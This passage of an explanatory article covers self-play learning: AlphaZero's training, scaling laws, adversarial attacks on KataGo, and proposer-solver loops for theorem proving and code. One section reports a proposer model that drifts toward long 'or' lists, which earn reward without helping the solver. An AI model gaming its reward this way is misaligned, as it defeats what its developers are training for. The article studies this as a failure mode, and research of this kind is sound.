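According to a formula that Finzi and colleagues fit to published results, the epiplexity of a trillion tokens of text levels off at about 90 billion bits (11 gigabytes) as computing power grows, compared with about 5 billion bits for a trillion tokens of 32-by-32-pixel images. This difference might help explain why training on text prepares models for so many tasks. The figures are probably too high because they use the area method, and they assume that the learner is a neural network. Finzi and colleagues can prove only that, if one-way functions exist, some sources of *n*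 bits have an epiplexity that grows at least in proportion to log *n*. This is a much weaker result, since log₂ *n* is only 40 for a trillion bits.

In *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026) tested the link between epiplexity and transfer, which they call "largely untested". They trained one network on each of five collections of text, including Wikipedia and program code, and compared epiplexity with average accuracy on seven other tasks. The correlation was 0.88, but with only five data points its statistical significance was borderline (*p* = 0.05).

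They also chose training text to maximise estimated epiplexity. For a model with 1.3 billion weights, this raised average accuracy on ten tasks from 42.2 percent to 43.3, compared with 42.8 for the best earlier selection method. In another experiment, they rewarded a copy of the language model GPT-2 for writing text with high epiplexity and trained a second copy on that text. After fine-tuning, the second copy averaged 76.7 out of 100 on a set of language tasks, while the original GPT-2 averaged 73.9. But training on text from an unrewarded copy gave 76.0, so most of the gain didn't depend on the reward. When both networks started with random weights, the method gave essentially no improvement. The data-processing inequality may explain this, since neither network started with any information about English.

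*Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* (2026) applies epiplexity to language models that set their own problems.

### Is unfolding consequences a gain in knowledge?

*Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) holds that more computation can give a learner access to more of what fixed data imply, but can't provide more information than the complete inputs contain. On this strict view, which is close to Hempel's, AlphaZero only gained access to what the rules already implied.

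Finzi and colleagues reply that this standard assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. For any real observer, having the rules and the training program is different from having the trained network, because producing the network takes thousands of hours of processor time. In their view, computation creates information, and AlphaZero learned a great deal.

Both views are consistent with all the theorems, so the disagreement is about which measure to call "information". The strict measure is right for facts that the rules leave open. A program can't discover, however long it plays itself, which opening its next opponent prefers or that a tournament has changed the rule for castling. But the strict measure is little help in comparing players, because it gives a beginner's network and a champion's almost the same score if the same program produced both. The rules already determine perfect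 play, so the data-processing inequality doesn't limit how well a program can learn to play from them.

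## How a chess program teaches itself, and how fast

AlphaZero starts with the rules of chess and improves by repeating one cycle. It plays against itself, using search to find better moves than its neural network would choose alone, and then trains the network to prefer those moves. Silver, Hubert and colleagues built the program at DeepMind in London and introduced it in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

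### One cycle

The network takes a position as input and returns a probability *p* for each legal move and a number *v* that predicts the result for the player to move. A win counts as 1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. The weights start out random, so both outputs are useless at first.

Before each move, the program runs 800 simulations. Each follows a line of play from the current position until it reaches a position new to the search. The network estimates the value of that position, unless the game is over there, in which case the rules determine the exact value. The program then updates the running average of every move along the line with this value, reversing the sign for the opponent's moves.

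Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, gives a typical formula for choosing which line to follow. At each position, the simulation takes the move with the highest value of

*Q* + 1.5 × *p* × √*N*/(1 + *n*),

where *Q* is the move's average value so far, *N* is the number of earlier simulations that passed through the position, and *n* is the number of those that chose this move. The second part is large for moves that the network favours and the search has rarely tried.

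Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.6 to a move that wins a pawn, 0.3 to a quiet move and 0.1 to a third move. Of the first 100 simulations, 80 take the pawn, 15 try the quiet move and 5 try the third. Taking the pawn turns out to allow a dangerous reply, so its average value drops to −0.2, while the quiet move averages 0.1. The formula now gives −0.2 + 0.11 = −0.09 for taking the pawn and 0.1 + 0.28 = 0.38 for the quiet move. Nearly all the remaining simulations therefore go to the quiet move, and the final counts might be 80, 680 and 40.

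As proportions, written π, these are 10, 85 and 5 percent. The program picks its move at random in these proportions, so it usually plays the quiet move, and continues until the game ends. The rules then give the result, *z*. Training adjusts the network's weights, θ, by gradient descent to reduce the loss

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p* + *c*‖θ‖²,

where the sum runs over all moves. The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. If the network predicted 0.4 and the game was a draw, it is 0.16. The second term penalises a mismatch between the network's probabilities and the search's proportions. In the example it is 1.19, and it would fall to 0.52 if the network learned to give 10, 85 and 5 percent itself. The last term, with a small constant *c*, keeps the weights from growing too large.

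After training, the network is more likely to favour the quiet move in similar positions, and search can use its simulations to look further ahead. The cycle keeps working as long as search plays better than the network alone. Braun measured how much search adds by freezing a network and changing only the number of simulations per move. Increasing them from 200 to 1,600 raised its score against the same opponent from 32 to 75 percent.

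Everything the program learns ultimately depends on how games end. While the network's estimates are still random, the only reliable values come from lines of play that reach checkmate or a draw. Once the network can evaluate positions just before checkmate, search can use those values to evaluate positions a few moves earlier, and so on back towards the opening.

This source weakened in an earlier version of Braun's system. To save computation, that version left the last part of long games out of the main training data and searched those positions less. The program then often failed to finish games it was winning, and around 30 percent of games reached the length limit. Those games had only estimated results, and training on the estimates made the program even worse at finishing games. It recovered after several changes, including full searches of endgame positions.

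AlphaZero received slightly more than the rules. Its network's layout matches the board's grid, its designers used the typical number of legal moves to scale the random noise that makes it explore, and very long games counted as draws.

### Hours, chips and games

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the computer chess champion of 2016, after four hours of training. After its full nine hours of training, it won 28 games of a 100-game match against Stockfish and drew the other 72. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

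Those hours involved a large amount of computation. Silver and colleagues used 5,000 first-generation TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, to play the games, and 64 newer ones to train the network. The full run took 44 million games. A person playing one game an hour, day and night, would need 5,000 years to play that many. One chip would have needed five years, which at 40 milliseconds a move implies about 90 moves per game, counting both sides, and some three trillion simulations in all.

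The games don't depend on each other, so thousands of chips can play them at the same time. The network's 700,000 training steps must run in order, but each step took only 46 milliseconds.

Later programs needed much less computation. KataGo, an open-source program for the board game Go, became stronger than ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, after 19 days of training on about 27 graphics chips (GPUs). *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) reports that this took 1.4 GPU-years, about a fiftieth of the 74 used for ELF.

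Wu tested KataGo's improvements by removing them one at a time in two-day runs. Without layers that combine information from the whole board, KataGo took 1.6 times as long to reach the same strength. KataGo also searches only a quarter of its moves deeply and plays the rest quickly, so that it finishes more games. Without this, training took 1.37 times as long. The six factors tested multiply to a speedup of about nine times. Wu suspects this understates the gain, and attributes some of the remaining difference to engineering.

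In September 2026, Braun reported a chess system that trained for 2.5 days on eight consumer GPUs. It played 3.25 million games and ran about 100 billion simulations. Renting the computer cost $43.20, not counting the experiments that led to the final design. Braun also tried mixing deep and quick searches, as KataGo does, but found no benefit. Chess games are shorter than Go games, so finished games are less scarce.

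| System | Game | Chips | Training time | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero (Silver and colleagues) | Chess | 5,064 TPUs | 9 hours | 44 million |
| KataGo (Wu) | Go | about 27 GPUs | 19 days | 4.2 million |
| Braun's system | Chess | 8 GPUs | 2.5 days | 3.25 million |

AlphaZero's run was the shortest of the three but used by far the most games, so training time is a poor guide to how much work a run involved. The table isn't a ranking of the methods, because the runs ended at different strengths and used different chips.

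The strength of the finished program also depends on how much it searches during play. Braun's system is rated 3,251 Elo with 100,000 simulations per move, which take an estimated five seconds or less. Its rating falls to 2,925 with 1,000 simulations and to 1,658 with no search. At those ratings, the version without search would score about one point in 10,000 games against the version with the deepest search. Much of the program's skill therefore comes from new computation at every move rather than from its 2.5 days of learning. The ratings are based on matches against Stockfish 13, so they don't translate directly into human ratings.

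### Counting the bits

A chess game has three possible results, so each result carries at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The results of AlphaZero's 44 million games carry at most about 70 million bits, or 9 megabytes. The true figure is lower because strong players draw often.

None of these bits comes from outside the rules, because the program chose every move itself, with the help of random numbers, and the rules determined the result.

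The count also leaves out most of what the network trains on. Each position comes with the proportion of the search's simulations that went to each legal move, and AlphaZero trained on 2.9 billion positions over the whole run, in batches of 4,096. These proportions also follow from the rules, the network and the random numbers, but computing them took trillions of simulations.

By comparison, a program learns little from a game's result. Wu notes that AlphaZero trains its value predictions on "only one noisy binary result per entire game" of Go. If a player loses because of one mistake in a corner, the program can't tell from the result where the mistake was. KataGo therefore also learns to predict the final score and which player will own each point of the board. Without these extra targets, training took 1.65 times as long to reach the same strength. The targets require no extra games,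 so two programs with otherwise identical methods can learn different amounts from the same number of games.

### How strength grows with computation

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much strength additional training buys. The game was Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Jones trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 to 9 cells wide. The best results for each amount of computation roughly fit

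Elo = 510 log₁₀ *C* − 430*b* − 4,400,

where *C* is the number of arithmetic operations in training, *b* is the width of the board and perfect play has a rating of zero. The formula applies between the level of random play and that of perfect play.

Ten times as much training adds about 500 Elo, and a program with twice its opponent's computation wins about two games in three. Making the board one cell wider multiplies the computation needed for perfect play by seven. Ten times as much training also makes up for doing about a fifteenth as much search during play.

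Because Elo grows with the logarithm of training time, a program improves more slowly the longer it trains. If it gains 500 Elo between its first and tenth hours of training, it will take until the hundredth hour to gain another 500 on the same hardware.

*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) reports the same kind of relation in Connect Four and Pentago. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) points out that Elo is itself a logarithmic scale. A tenfold increase in computation that adds 500 Elo multiplies the odds of winning by about 18, so by that measure the returns are not diminishing. But extra strength soon stops mattering against a fixed opponent, because a cheap phone can already beat the world chess champion.

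The pattern also appears outside self-play. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained programs on two single-player video games and calculated Elo by comparing the programs' scores on the same levels. Each tenfold increase in computation added 241 Elo in one game and 224 in the other. The fitted lines' predictions for runs with 100 times as much computation were about 80 Elo too high. In one of the games, a larger network did worse over one stretch than a smaller one given the same computation. Zheng and colleagues conclude that no such scaling law is likely to hold for every environment.

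These lines describe the best network for each budget, but a single network stops improving much sooner. Each of Jones's training runs levelled off, and so did Braun's. In 28 tests over 9.2 hours late in training, the second 14 averaged only 3 Elo higher than the first 14. Braun expects further training might add tens of Elo but not hundreds. A larger network, used in an attempt to continue, only matched the smaller one.

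Stockfish 13 at its strongest tested settings is about 400 Elo above this plateau, so the plateau is not the limit of chess skill. Braun suggests trying much larger networks, deeper search during self-play and a larger, fresher supply of training positions. On small Hex boards, by contrast, the best programs stop improving because they already play almost perfectly.

### Why chess suits this method

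Few tasks suit a self-teaching program as well as chess. The program has an exact copy of the rules, so it can find out where any sequence of moves leads without playing it on a real board. A robot planning how to pick up a glass has to rely on an approximate model of the glass. Practice is also fast in chess. One of AlphaZero's training games took about four seconds, while a drug trial takes years.

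The rules of chess also verify results perfectly, so a position that only looks winning can't be counted as a win. Braun's trouble with unfinished games shows that even a moderate share of estimated results can harm learning.

A program that plays a copy of itself also always faces an equally strong opponent. If a player loses 99 percent of games, each result carries only about 0.08 bits on average, because the outcome is almost certain in advance. In an even match without draws, each result carries a full bit. A beginner learns little from losing to a champion, but AlphaZero starts against an opponent that also plays at random, and the two improve together. Plaat's textbook *Learning to Play* (2020) describes self-play methods as teaching themselves which examples to learn from. Mathematics has a comparable verifier, the proof checker, but no built-in opponent.

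Self-play can still waste practice. AlphaZero starts every game from the opening position, so it must play through the early moves before it can practise later positions. According to *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026), starting some games from well-chosen intermediate positions speeds up learning, especially early in training. Braun's system starts about half its games from positions in earlier games where the search had found a good alternative move.

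### Strategies that self-play never meets

A program that practises against itself meets only the kinds of positions it tends to create. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for weaknesses outside that range by training a second program to beat KataGo. The attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and used KataGo's own network in its search to predict the replies.

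The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. It won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search. Wang and colleagues then blocked that trick and trained another attacker, which lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. This second attacker won more than 97 percent of games when KataGo used enough search to be superhuman, and 72 percent when KataGo used 10 million simulations per move. Training it took less than 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo.

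The attacker is a bad Go player that amateurs can beat. But it beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat amateurs. No set of Elo ratings can represent this circle, because under Elo a player who beats a stronger opponent should also beat a weaker one. A rating earned against ordinary opponents is therefore a poor guide to how a program handles strange ones. Human experts learned the ring strategy and used it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

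KataGo's developer responded by starting a small fraction of the program's practice games from positions with such rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, found that the original attacker no longer won any games. But after retraining with 8 percent of the computation used for the defence, the attacker won 92 percent of games with a slight variation of the same strategy. Another attacker won 56 percent of games against KataGo's May 2024 version, even when KataGo used 65,536 simulations per move.

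Tseng and colleagues also tried nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns training against each other. The final defender could beat all the earlier attackers, but a new attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the computation used to train the defender, won 81 percent of games against it. The defender was running 512 simulations per move, which is enough for superhuman play. The team then built a Go program with a vision transformer, a different kind of network, and ring attacks beat that too. They think self-play itself is a likely remaining cause of the weakness.

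The rules of Go fully determine what happens to a ring of stones, and people can explain the defence to a beginner in a few minutes. KataGo had far more computation than it needed to learn this defence, but used almost none of it on such positions. Even after many practice games with rings, what it learned about one shape did not carry over reliably to slightly different ones. More games of the usual kind are therefore unlikely to fix this weakness.

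### Is the knowledge new?

Much of what AlphaZero learned was already known to people. In its practice games, it found and often played the twelve most popular human openings. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) reports that simple formulas applied to the network's internal activity can recover many human chess concepts, although not completely.

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut and colleagues (2023) looked for chess concepts that people did not have. They extracted concepts from AlphaZero's network and turned them into puzzles for four top grandmasters. The grandmasters solved puzzles on their own, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

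In one puzzle, AlphaZero moves a bishop to a square where it controls the centre, while the grandmaster had chosen a more natural retreat. After studying AlphaZero's continuation, the grandmaster called a later bishop move "something new". The grandmaster's score on the concept rose by two puzzles out of four. Four puzzles are too few to rule out luck, but the result suggests that at least some of AlphaZero's knowledge was new to an expert and that people can learn it.

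This knowledge consists of consequences of the rules, since nothing came in from outside after training began. AlphaZero is a fixed model. Its network had the same number of weights, connected in the same way, throughout training, so every strategy it learned was already a possible setting of those weights before the first game. The bishop move is also a consequence of the rules, and grandmasters could always have written it down in ordinary chess notation but had not thought to play it.

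KataGo and Braun's system differ slightly, because both switched during training to larger networks that could represent more strategies. But their engineers chose the sizes, and what the larger networks learned still followed from the rules.

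## Self-play beyond board games: why it stalls and what keeps it going

Mathematics and programming also have exact rules, so a language model might teach itself either subject much as AlphaZero taught itself chess. Most attempts at this use a loop with three roles. A *proposer* sets problems, a *solver* tries each one several times, and a *verifier* grades the answers. The solver trains on the results, and in most systems the proposer trains too, so that its problems get harder as the solver improves.

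Designers of these loops have to build some things that come with chess. In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can check the learner's proofs, but no equally strong opponent keeps practice at the right level. Every practice game of chess is also an example of the task itself, but the rules of mathematics don't determine which of the infinitely many true statements are worth proving, or which ones a beginner can only just prove, so the proposer has to find them.

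*Boundless Socratic Learning with Language Games* (Schaul, 2024) argues that a program can master any skill in a closed system, where it gets no information from outside, if three conditions hold. The feedback must carry enough information and reward what the designers want. The program's practice must cover every kind of case that matters. The program must also have enough memory and computing power.

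Schaul gives the example of a program that tries to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that was still open in 2024. The program works with a proof checker, a collection of theorems and conjectures, and a growing list of lemmas, which are smaller results that help prove larger ones. It earns a point for each new proof of a statement in the collection. With enough time, it might build up the lemmas it needs for the hypothesis. The checker's feedback is reliable but doesn't guarantee coverage, because the program could keep adding lemmas without ever finding the ones it needs.

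### Self-play for proofs

In expert iteration, the simplest way to train a prover, the model attempts a fixed list of theorems, with no proposer to add new ones, and trains on the proofs that pass the checker. This stops working once the remaining theorems are too hard. Dong and Ma (2025), in *STP*, had a partly trained model write 2.5 million proofs for theorems it had not yet solved. Only 131 were correct, so the model had almost nothing to train on.

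The Self-play Theorem Prover (STP) adds a proposer, which receives a theorem with its proof and writes a related statement. It turned 1 + *x*² ≤ (1 + *x*)², for *x* between 0 and 1, into 1 + *xⁿ* ≤ (1 + *x*)²ⁿ for every positive whole number *n*. The solver attempts each statement 32 times, and the proposer then trains on the statements that the solver proved at least once but in no more than a quarter of its attempts. The solver proved at least 47 percent of the proposer's statements, which gave the solver far more to train on.

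A statement can also be hard just because it is long and messy. STP therefore discards the 20% of statements whose proofs are shortest relative to the statement's length. It also gives more weight to statements that resemble the unproved theorems.

Over 48 rounds and 241 million attempted proofs, STP proved 28.5 percent of the roughly 89,000 statements in LeanWorkbook, a collection of problems translated into Lean. The best earlier result, from expert iteration, was 13.2 percent. No prover could reach 100 percent, because many of the translations leave out an assumption and so have no proof. After checking 20 unproved statements by hand, Dong and Ma estimated that the highest possible score is between 39 and 69 percent.

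Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, studied how such loops break down. They trained a model with 7 billion weights on 3,323 Lean problems for about 200 rounds. The proposer is given a problem that the solver has not yet solved and writes a simpler, related one. In one version, they rewarded the proposer only for problems that were hard but not impossible for the solver. Long lists of alternatives joined by "or" gradually came to make up more than 80 percent of the proposer's problems, compared with less than 10 percent of the original ones, and the conclusions grew to nearly ten times the normal length. The solver could prove many of these statements, but the extra practice did little to help it with the original problems.

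The full system, Self-Guided Self-Play, adds a third copy of the model as a guide, which scores each new problem for clarity and for relevance to the unsolved problem. The proposer's reward is the new problem's difficulty score multiplied by the guide's score, so an unclear or irrelevant problem gets little reward, even if it is hard.

Fitted curves level off at 67.1 percent of problems solved with the guide and 65.5 percent without it. This gain is small, not far above the 1.1 percent below which Bailey and colleagues advise caution. The full system's final level is 7 percent higher than that of ordinary reinforcement learning, which has no proposer. Self-Guided Self-Play eventually solved almost 10 percent of the 1,346 problems that ordinary reinforcement learning never solved.

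The 7-billion-weight model also solved more problems over its 200 rounds than a related 671-billion-weight model did with four attempts at each problem. But by then the smaller model had made about 1,600 attempts at each problem, so this doesn't show that it had become the better prover.

Bailey and colleagues found other ways the loop can stall. When the proposer no longer saw the unsolved problems and had no guide, it still set plenty of difficult problems, but the system did no better than with no proposer. When they froze the proposer, the solver soon mastered the kinds of problem the proposer set and had little left to practice on, although this version still beat ordinary reinforcement learning. With a different training method, the solver's attempts became so alike that it solved most problems either every time or never. The proposer gets no reward in either case, so it stopped learning.

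The guide's standards came partly from people. During a long test run, Bailey and colleagues read the generated problems and kept rewriting the guide's instructions so that it would give lower scores to problems with the flaws they found. Chess doesn't need this kind of judgement, because every practice game is the same task.

### Self-play for code

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used one model as both proposer and solver, with problems based on computer programs. For a program that sorts lists, the solver might have to predict the output for 3, 1, 2, or find an input that gives 1, 2, 3. In a third kind of problem, the solver gets a description and several input-output pairs and has to write the program. Running the code in Python shows whether an answer is right.

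The proposer's reward is one minus the solver's success rate, except that a problem the solver never gets right earns nothing. A problem the solver gets right once in eight attempts therefore earns 0.875.

A coding model with 7 billion weights improved from 56.6 to 61.6 percent on coding tests and from 23.9 to 39.1 percent on mathematics tests, although it had practised only on code. Its combined average was 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on problems from people. The self-play loop used no human-written problems, but unlike AlphaZero, the model had already learned from a large amount of human text and code.

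Larger models gained more. The combined average rose by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion weights, 10.2 for 7 billion and 13.2 for 14 billion. On tests similar to the practice problems, the smallest model levelled off after about 200 training steps while the others kept improving. This fits Schaul's condition about capacity.

Zhao and colleagues started the loop with a single example, a program that returns its input unchanged. Wei Liu and colleagues write in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain* that the proposer tends to produce trivial problems much like that example. These problems earn the proposer no reward because the solver always gets them right. But Absolute Zero still adds every valid problem to the pool it uses for the proposer's examples and the solver's spare practice problems.

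R-Zero, which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2025, trains one model to propose problems and another to solve them, and it doesn't need a program to check the answers. It treats the solver's most common answer as correct, so if most attempts contain the same mistake, training reinforces that mistake. Liu and colleagues report that R-Zero's performance peaks early and then declines.

Later systems changed how the proposer works. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) keeps R-Zero's loop but shows the proposer some human-written problems and selects problems of medium difficulty for training. *Direct Self-Evolving Optimization* (2026) doesn't train a proposer. A frozen model rewrites existing problems, and the current solver's results determine which versions to keep.

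### How much is left to learn in each round

Liu and colleagues attribute these failures to a shortage of *learnable information*. They measure it as epiplexity, the amount of structure that a given solver can learn from the problems.

Their experiments used the same kinds of coding problem as Absolute Zero. Stronger proposers produced problems with more learnable information. Problems that required writing a program contained much more of it than problems that required predicting an input or output. As the solver got larger, the amount it could learn first rose and then fell, which the team attributes to large models memorising the data.

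In a second experiment, the team measured learnable information over repeated rounds of self-play. It fluctuated instead of growing, while the solver got worse and the proposer's problems fell into a few repeated patterns. These small diagnostic experiments don't establish that the lack of learnable information caused the decline.

Liu and colleagues propose three remedies, which they have not tested:

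- **Keep all three roles improving.** Setting and marking a problem is often easier than solving it, so a model can train a better solver than itself. The solver's gains should then feed back into the proposer and the verifier, for example by using its best solutions to write new problems.
- **Let the model grow.** A solver of fixed size may be unable to absorb richer problems, so designers should add weights or allow longer reasoning as training goes on.
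- **Look for outside information.** The proposer should notice where the solver fails, search for relevant material and build problems from it.

*Dr. Zero* (2026) goes some way towards the last of these. People supply no questions or answers, but its proposer and solver use a search engine, so they can draw on facts that were not in the original model.

### When growth is guaranteed

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, prove that under certain assumptions the number of problems a solver can solve grows exponentially. They represent all possible problems as points in an infinite network, and link two problems only if every solver of the kind in use has similar success rates on both.

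In each round, the solver trains on problems whose solutions it already has. Afterwards it can reliably solve all but a fraction ε of them, where ε is the *training error*. The proposer then replaces each problem with a random neighbour. Since neighbours are about equally hard, the solver has a fair chance of solving the neighbour of any problem it has mastered. The new problems it can solve become the next training set.

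How fast this spreads depends on how well connected the network is, as measured by its *conductance*, Φ. For any finite group of problems, we can calculate what share of the link ends attached to them belongs to links that lead out of the group. Φ is the lowest value this share reaches or approaches across all finite groups.

For example, suppose every problem has three neighbours and the links never form a loop. A connected group of *n* problems has 3*n* link ends, and *n* + 2 of its links lead outside. As the group grows, the share of link ends that lead outside approaches one third, so Φ = 1/3. In a single endless chain of problems, only two links lead out of a connected group, however large it is, so Φ = 0.

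Chen and Li prove exponential growth whenever ε is below Φ²/2. In the three-neighbour network this is 1/18, or about 5.6 percent. After *t* rounds, the number of problems that the solver can reliably solve is at least a constant times

((1 − ε)/(1 − Φ²/2))²ᵗ.

With a training error of 1 percent, this minimum grows by about 10 percent per round. Each random step spreads the training set over more problems, while errors remove some of them. Below the threshold, random steps add problems faster than errors remove them.

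The theorem guarantees nothing for the endless chain. It also doesn't cover one of Chen and Li's own examples, finding a secret exponent *a* from the value of *gᵃ*. Multiplying that value by *g* gives the same problem for *a* + 1, so the two are about equally hard. But these problems are linked in a single finite ring, and the theorem requires an infinite, well-connected network.

Solving more problems doesn't always mean knowing more mathematics, since anyone who can add can solve infinitely many sums. Chen and Li also count the problems within a few links of those the solver knows, and they design a proposer that favours moves into new regions. Suppose problems come in dense clusters of 1,000, and each problem also has a link to each of three other clusters. A random step leaves the cluster about 0.3 percent of the time, compared with about 75 percent for a step by the improved proposer.

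### Remembering the previous problem

Jiang (2026), in *Can Self-Play Keep Improving Itself?*, asks how large the training error can be before a self-play loop stalls, if the solver may forget any problem it is not currently training on. The main example is the three-neighbour network with every link replaced by a chain of *L* links. For *L* = 10, the conductance is 1/39, so Chen and Li's theorem guarantees growth only if the training error is below 0.033 percent.

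One simple proposer is a *lazy random walk*, which keeps the current problem half the time and otherwise moves to a random neighbour. In the middle of a chain, it steps backwards as often as forwards, so crossing ten links takes hundreds of rounds. Very little of the training set is at the edge of what the solver can solve at any one time. A solver that forgets only those problems therefore has a tiny training error but never gets any further.

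Jiang proves that such a solver can stall the lazy walk at any training error above

(3/2)(1 − 2^(−1/(2*L*)))².

For *L* = 10, the part in brackets is 1 − 0.966 = 0.034, and 1.5 times its square is about 0.0017, so the walk tolerates at most about 0.17 percent error.

Now suppose the proposer records which problem each new problem came from and never goes straight back to it. Every problem moves one link outwards per round and crosses the chain in ten rounds. Each chain ends in a fork, so the number of problems at the frontier would double every ten rounds if none were lost. If the solver loses a fraction ε of them each round, a fraction (1 − ε)¹⁰ survives all ten. The frontier grows if 2(1 − ε)¹⁰ is greater than 1, so ε must be below 1 − 2^(−1/10), or 6.7 percent. The frontier grows by about 20 percent every ten rounds at 5 percent error, but can shrink by 13 percent at 8 percent error.

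| Links per chain | Most error the lazy walk can tolerate | Error tolerated with one remembered problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9% | 50% |
| 10 | 0.17% | 6.7% |
| 100 | 0.0018% | 0.69% |

Making the chains ten times longer reduces the limit for the lazy walk about a hundredfold, but reduces the tolerance of the proposer with memory only about tenfold.

Practising old problems helps only if the proposer can tell which direction to move in. If half of each round's training comes from earlier rounds, learning with the proposer with memory continues at error rates up to at least 50 percent, on chains of any length. With the lazy walk, learning can still stall at an error rate of 0.17 percent on chains of ten, however much the solver practises old problems.

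Jiang also proves a limit for a wide class of memoryless proposers, which follow the same rule in every round and use only the nearby network and the solver's success rates. The class includes simplified versions of the scoring rules in STP, R-Zero and Absolute Zero. On long enough chains, none of these proposers can tolerate more than a constant divided by *L*². But the constant is very large. Even for proposers that use only the network one link away, chains need about 10³² links before this limit falls below the tolerance with memory. On chains of ten links, a better-designed memoryless proposer might do much better than the lazy walk.

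### Where real systems depart from the theory

Jiang's figures describe the worst case, in which the solver forgets exactly the problems that matter most for progress. Real networks forget, but nothing suggests they forget so selectively. STP also guards against forgetting by training on proofs from its last three rounds and periodically retraining the original model on all correct proofs found so far. An error above 0.17 percent therefore doesn't mean a real loop will stall.

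Other assumptions are probably too generous. Both theorems assume that a solver does about equally well on neighbouring problems, but KataGo learned to defend against one ring attack in Go and still lost to slight variations of it. Both also assume that the verifier never accepts a wrong answer, which R-Zero's majority vote can't guarantee. Finally, both assume that the solver can reach the same low training error on each new set of problems, but a small model may run out of capacity.

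Nobody knows the shape of the real network of problems. In Jiang's example the links never form a loop, so a proposer that avoids going straight back always moves outwards. In a network with loops, it could return to old problems without reversing a step. The proposers in both theorems also build each new problem from a single earlier one. Chen and Li note that a mathematician who knows that *X* implies *Y* and that *Y* implies *Z* can combine the two, but their model doesn't represent this.

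Neither theorem covers a proposer that works towards a chosen target. Self-Guided Self-Play uses such a proposer and takes its targets from a list of unsolved problems that people supplied.

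## How much a reward can teach, and whether it adds new abilities

Models that practise on their own problems get very little feedback. A model may write an attempt thousands of tokens long, and the verifier marks it only as pass or fail. Developers now train most language models this way, through *reinforcement learning*, after training on text has produced a *base model*. The model tries each problem several times, and training makes the tokens of successful attempts more likely and those of failed attempts less likely. Researchers disagree about whether this gives the model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably.

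### The information in one mark

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability *p*. A pass then carries log₂(1/*p*) bits and a fail carries log₂(1/(1 − *p*)). Weighting each by how often it happens gives the average,

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*).

This is 1 bit when *p* is one half, 0.54 bits when *p* is 1/8, and about 0.011 bits when *p* is 1/1000. On average, no learner can get more information than this from a mark.

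Text carries much more information than a reward because it contains the right answer. The essay *bits per sample* gives the example of an untrained model that has to continue "The sky is" by choosing among about 100,000 tokens. If the model sees that the next word is "blue", it learns log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits. If it has to guess and is told only whether it was right, it learns about 0.0002 bits on average, because the guess is almost always wrong and rules out just one word.

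On average, a mark can't carry more information than the right answer, because anyone who has the answer can mark the guess. If three answers have probabilities of ½, ¼ and ¼, the right answer carries 1.5 bits on average, and a mark for guessing the most likely one carries only 1 bit. The essay also suggests that a mark carries more information than the answer once *p* is above one half, which can't be right on average.

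### Estimates for whole training runs

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that each token of text gives a model at most 16 bits of information at the start of training, and about 3 bits for most of training, when the model can already predict much of what comes next. Reinforcement learning gives at most one bit per attempt. If an attempt takes 10,000 tokens, as was typical for the reasoning models of 2025, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token, or 30,000 times less than text. An attempt at a task that takes a person an hour or two might take a million tokens, which would give about three million times less information per token than text.

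Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* calculates that a run with 10,000 mathematics problems and 32 attempts at each provides at most one bit per attempt, or 320,000 bits (40 kilobytes) in total. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, made 5.3 million attempts during training, so by the same calculation its rewards carried at most 660 kilobytes. If so little information comes in, a small change to the network should be able to hold it. Thinking Machines tested this by freezing a model with 8 billion weights and training only an add-on with 3 million. On mathematics problems, this worked as well as training the whole network.

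These figures are upper limits, and a learner may gain much less from either kind of data. A verifier that gives partial credit can provide more than one bit per attempt.

### Keeping the success rate near one half

A pass-or-fail reward gives the most information when attempts succeed half the time. Self-play in chess automatically keeps the success rate near this level, but with a fixed list of problems, designers have to arrange this themselves.

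Common training methods compare several attempts at the same problem, so the model learns nothing from a problem if all the attempts get the same mark. With eight attempts, the chance of at least one pass and one fail is 99 percent at a success rate of 1/2, 66 percent at 1/8, and 0.8 percent at 1/1000.

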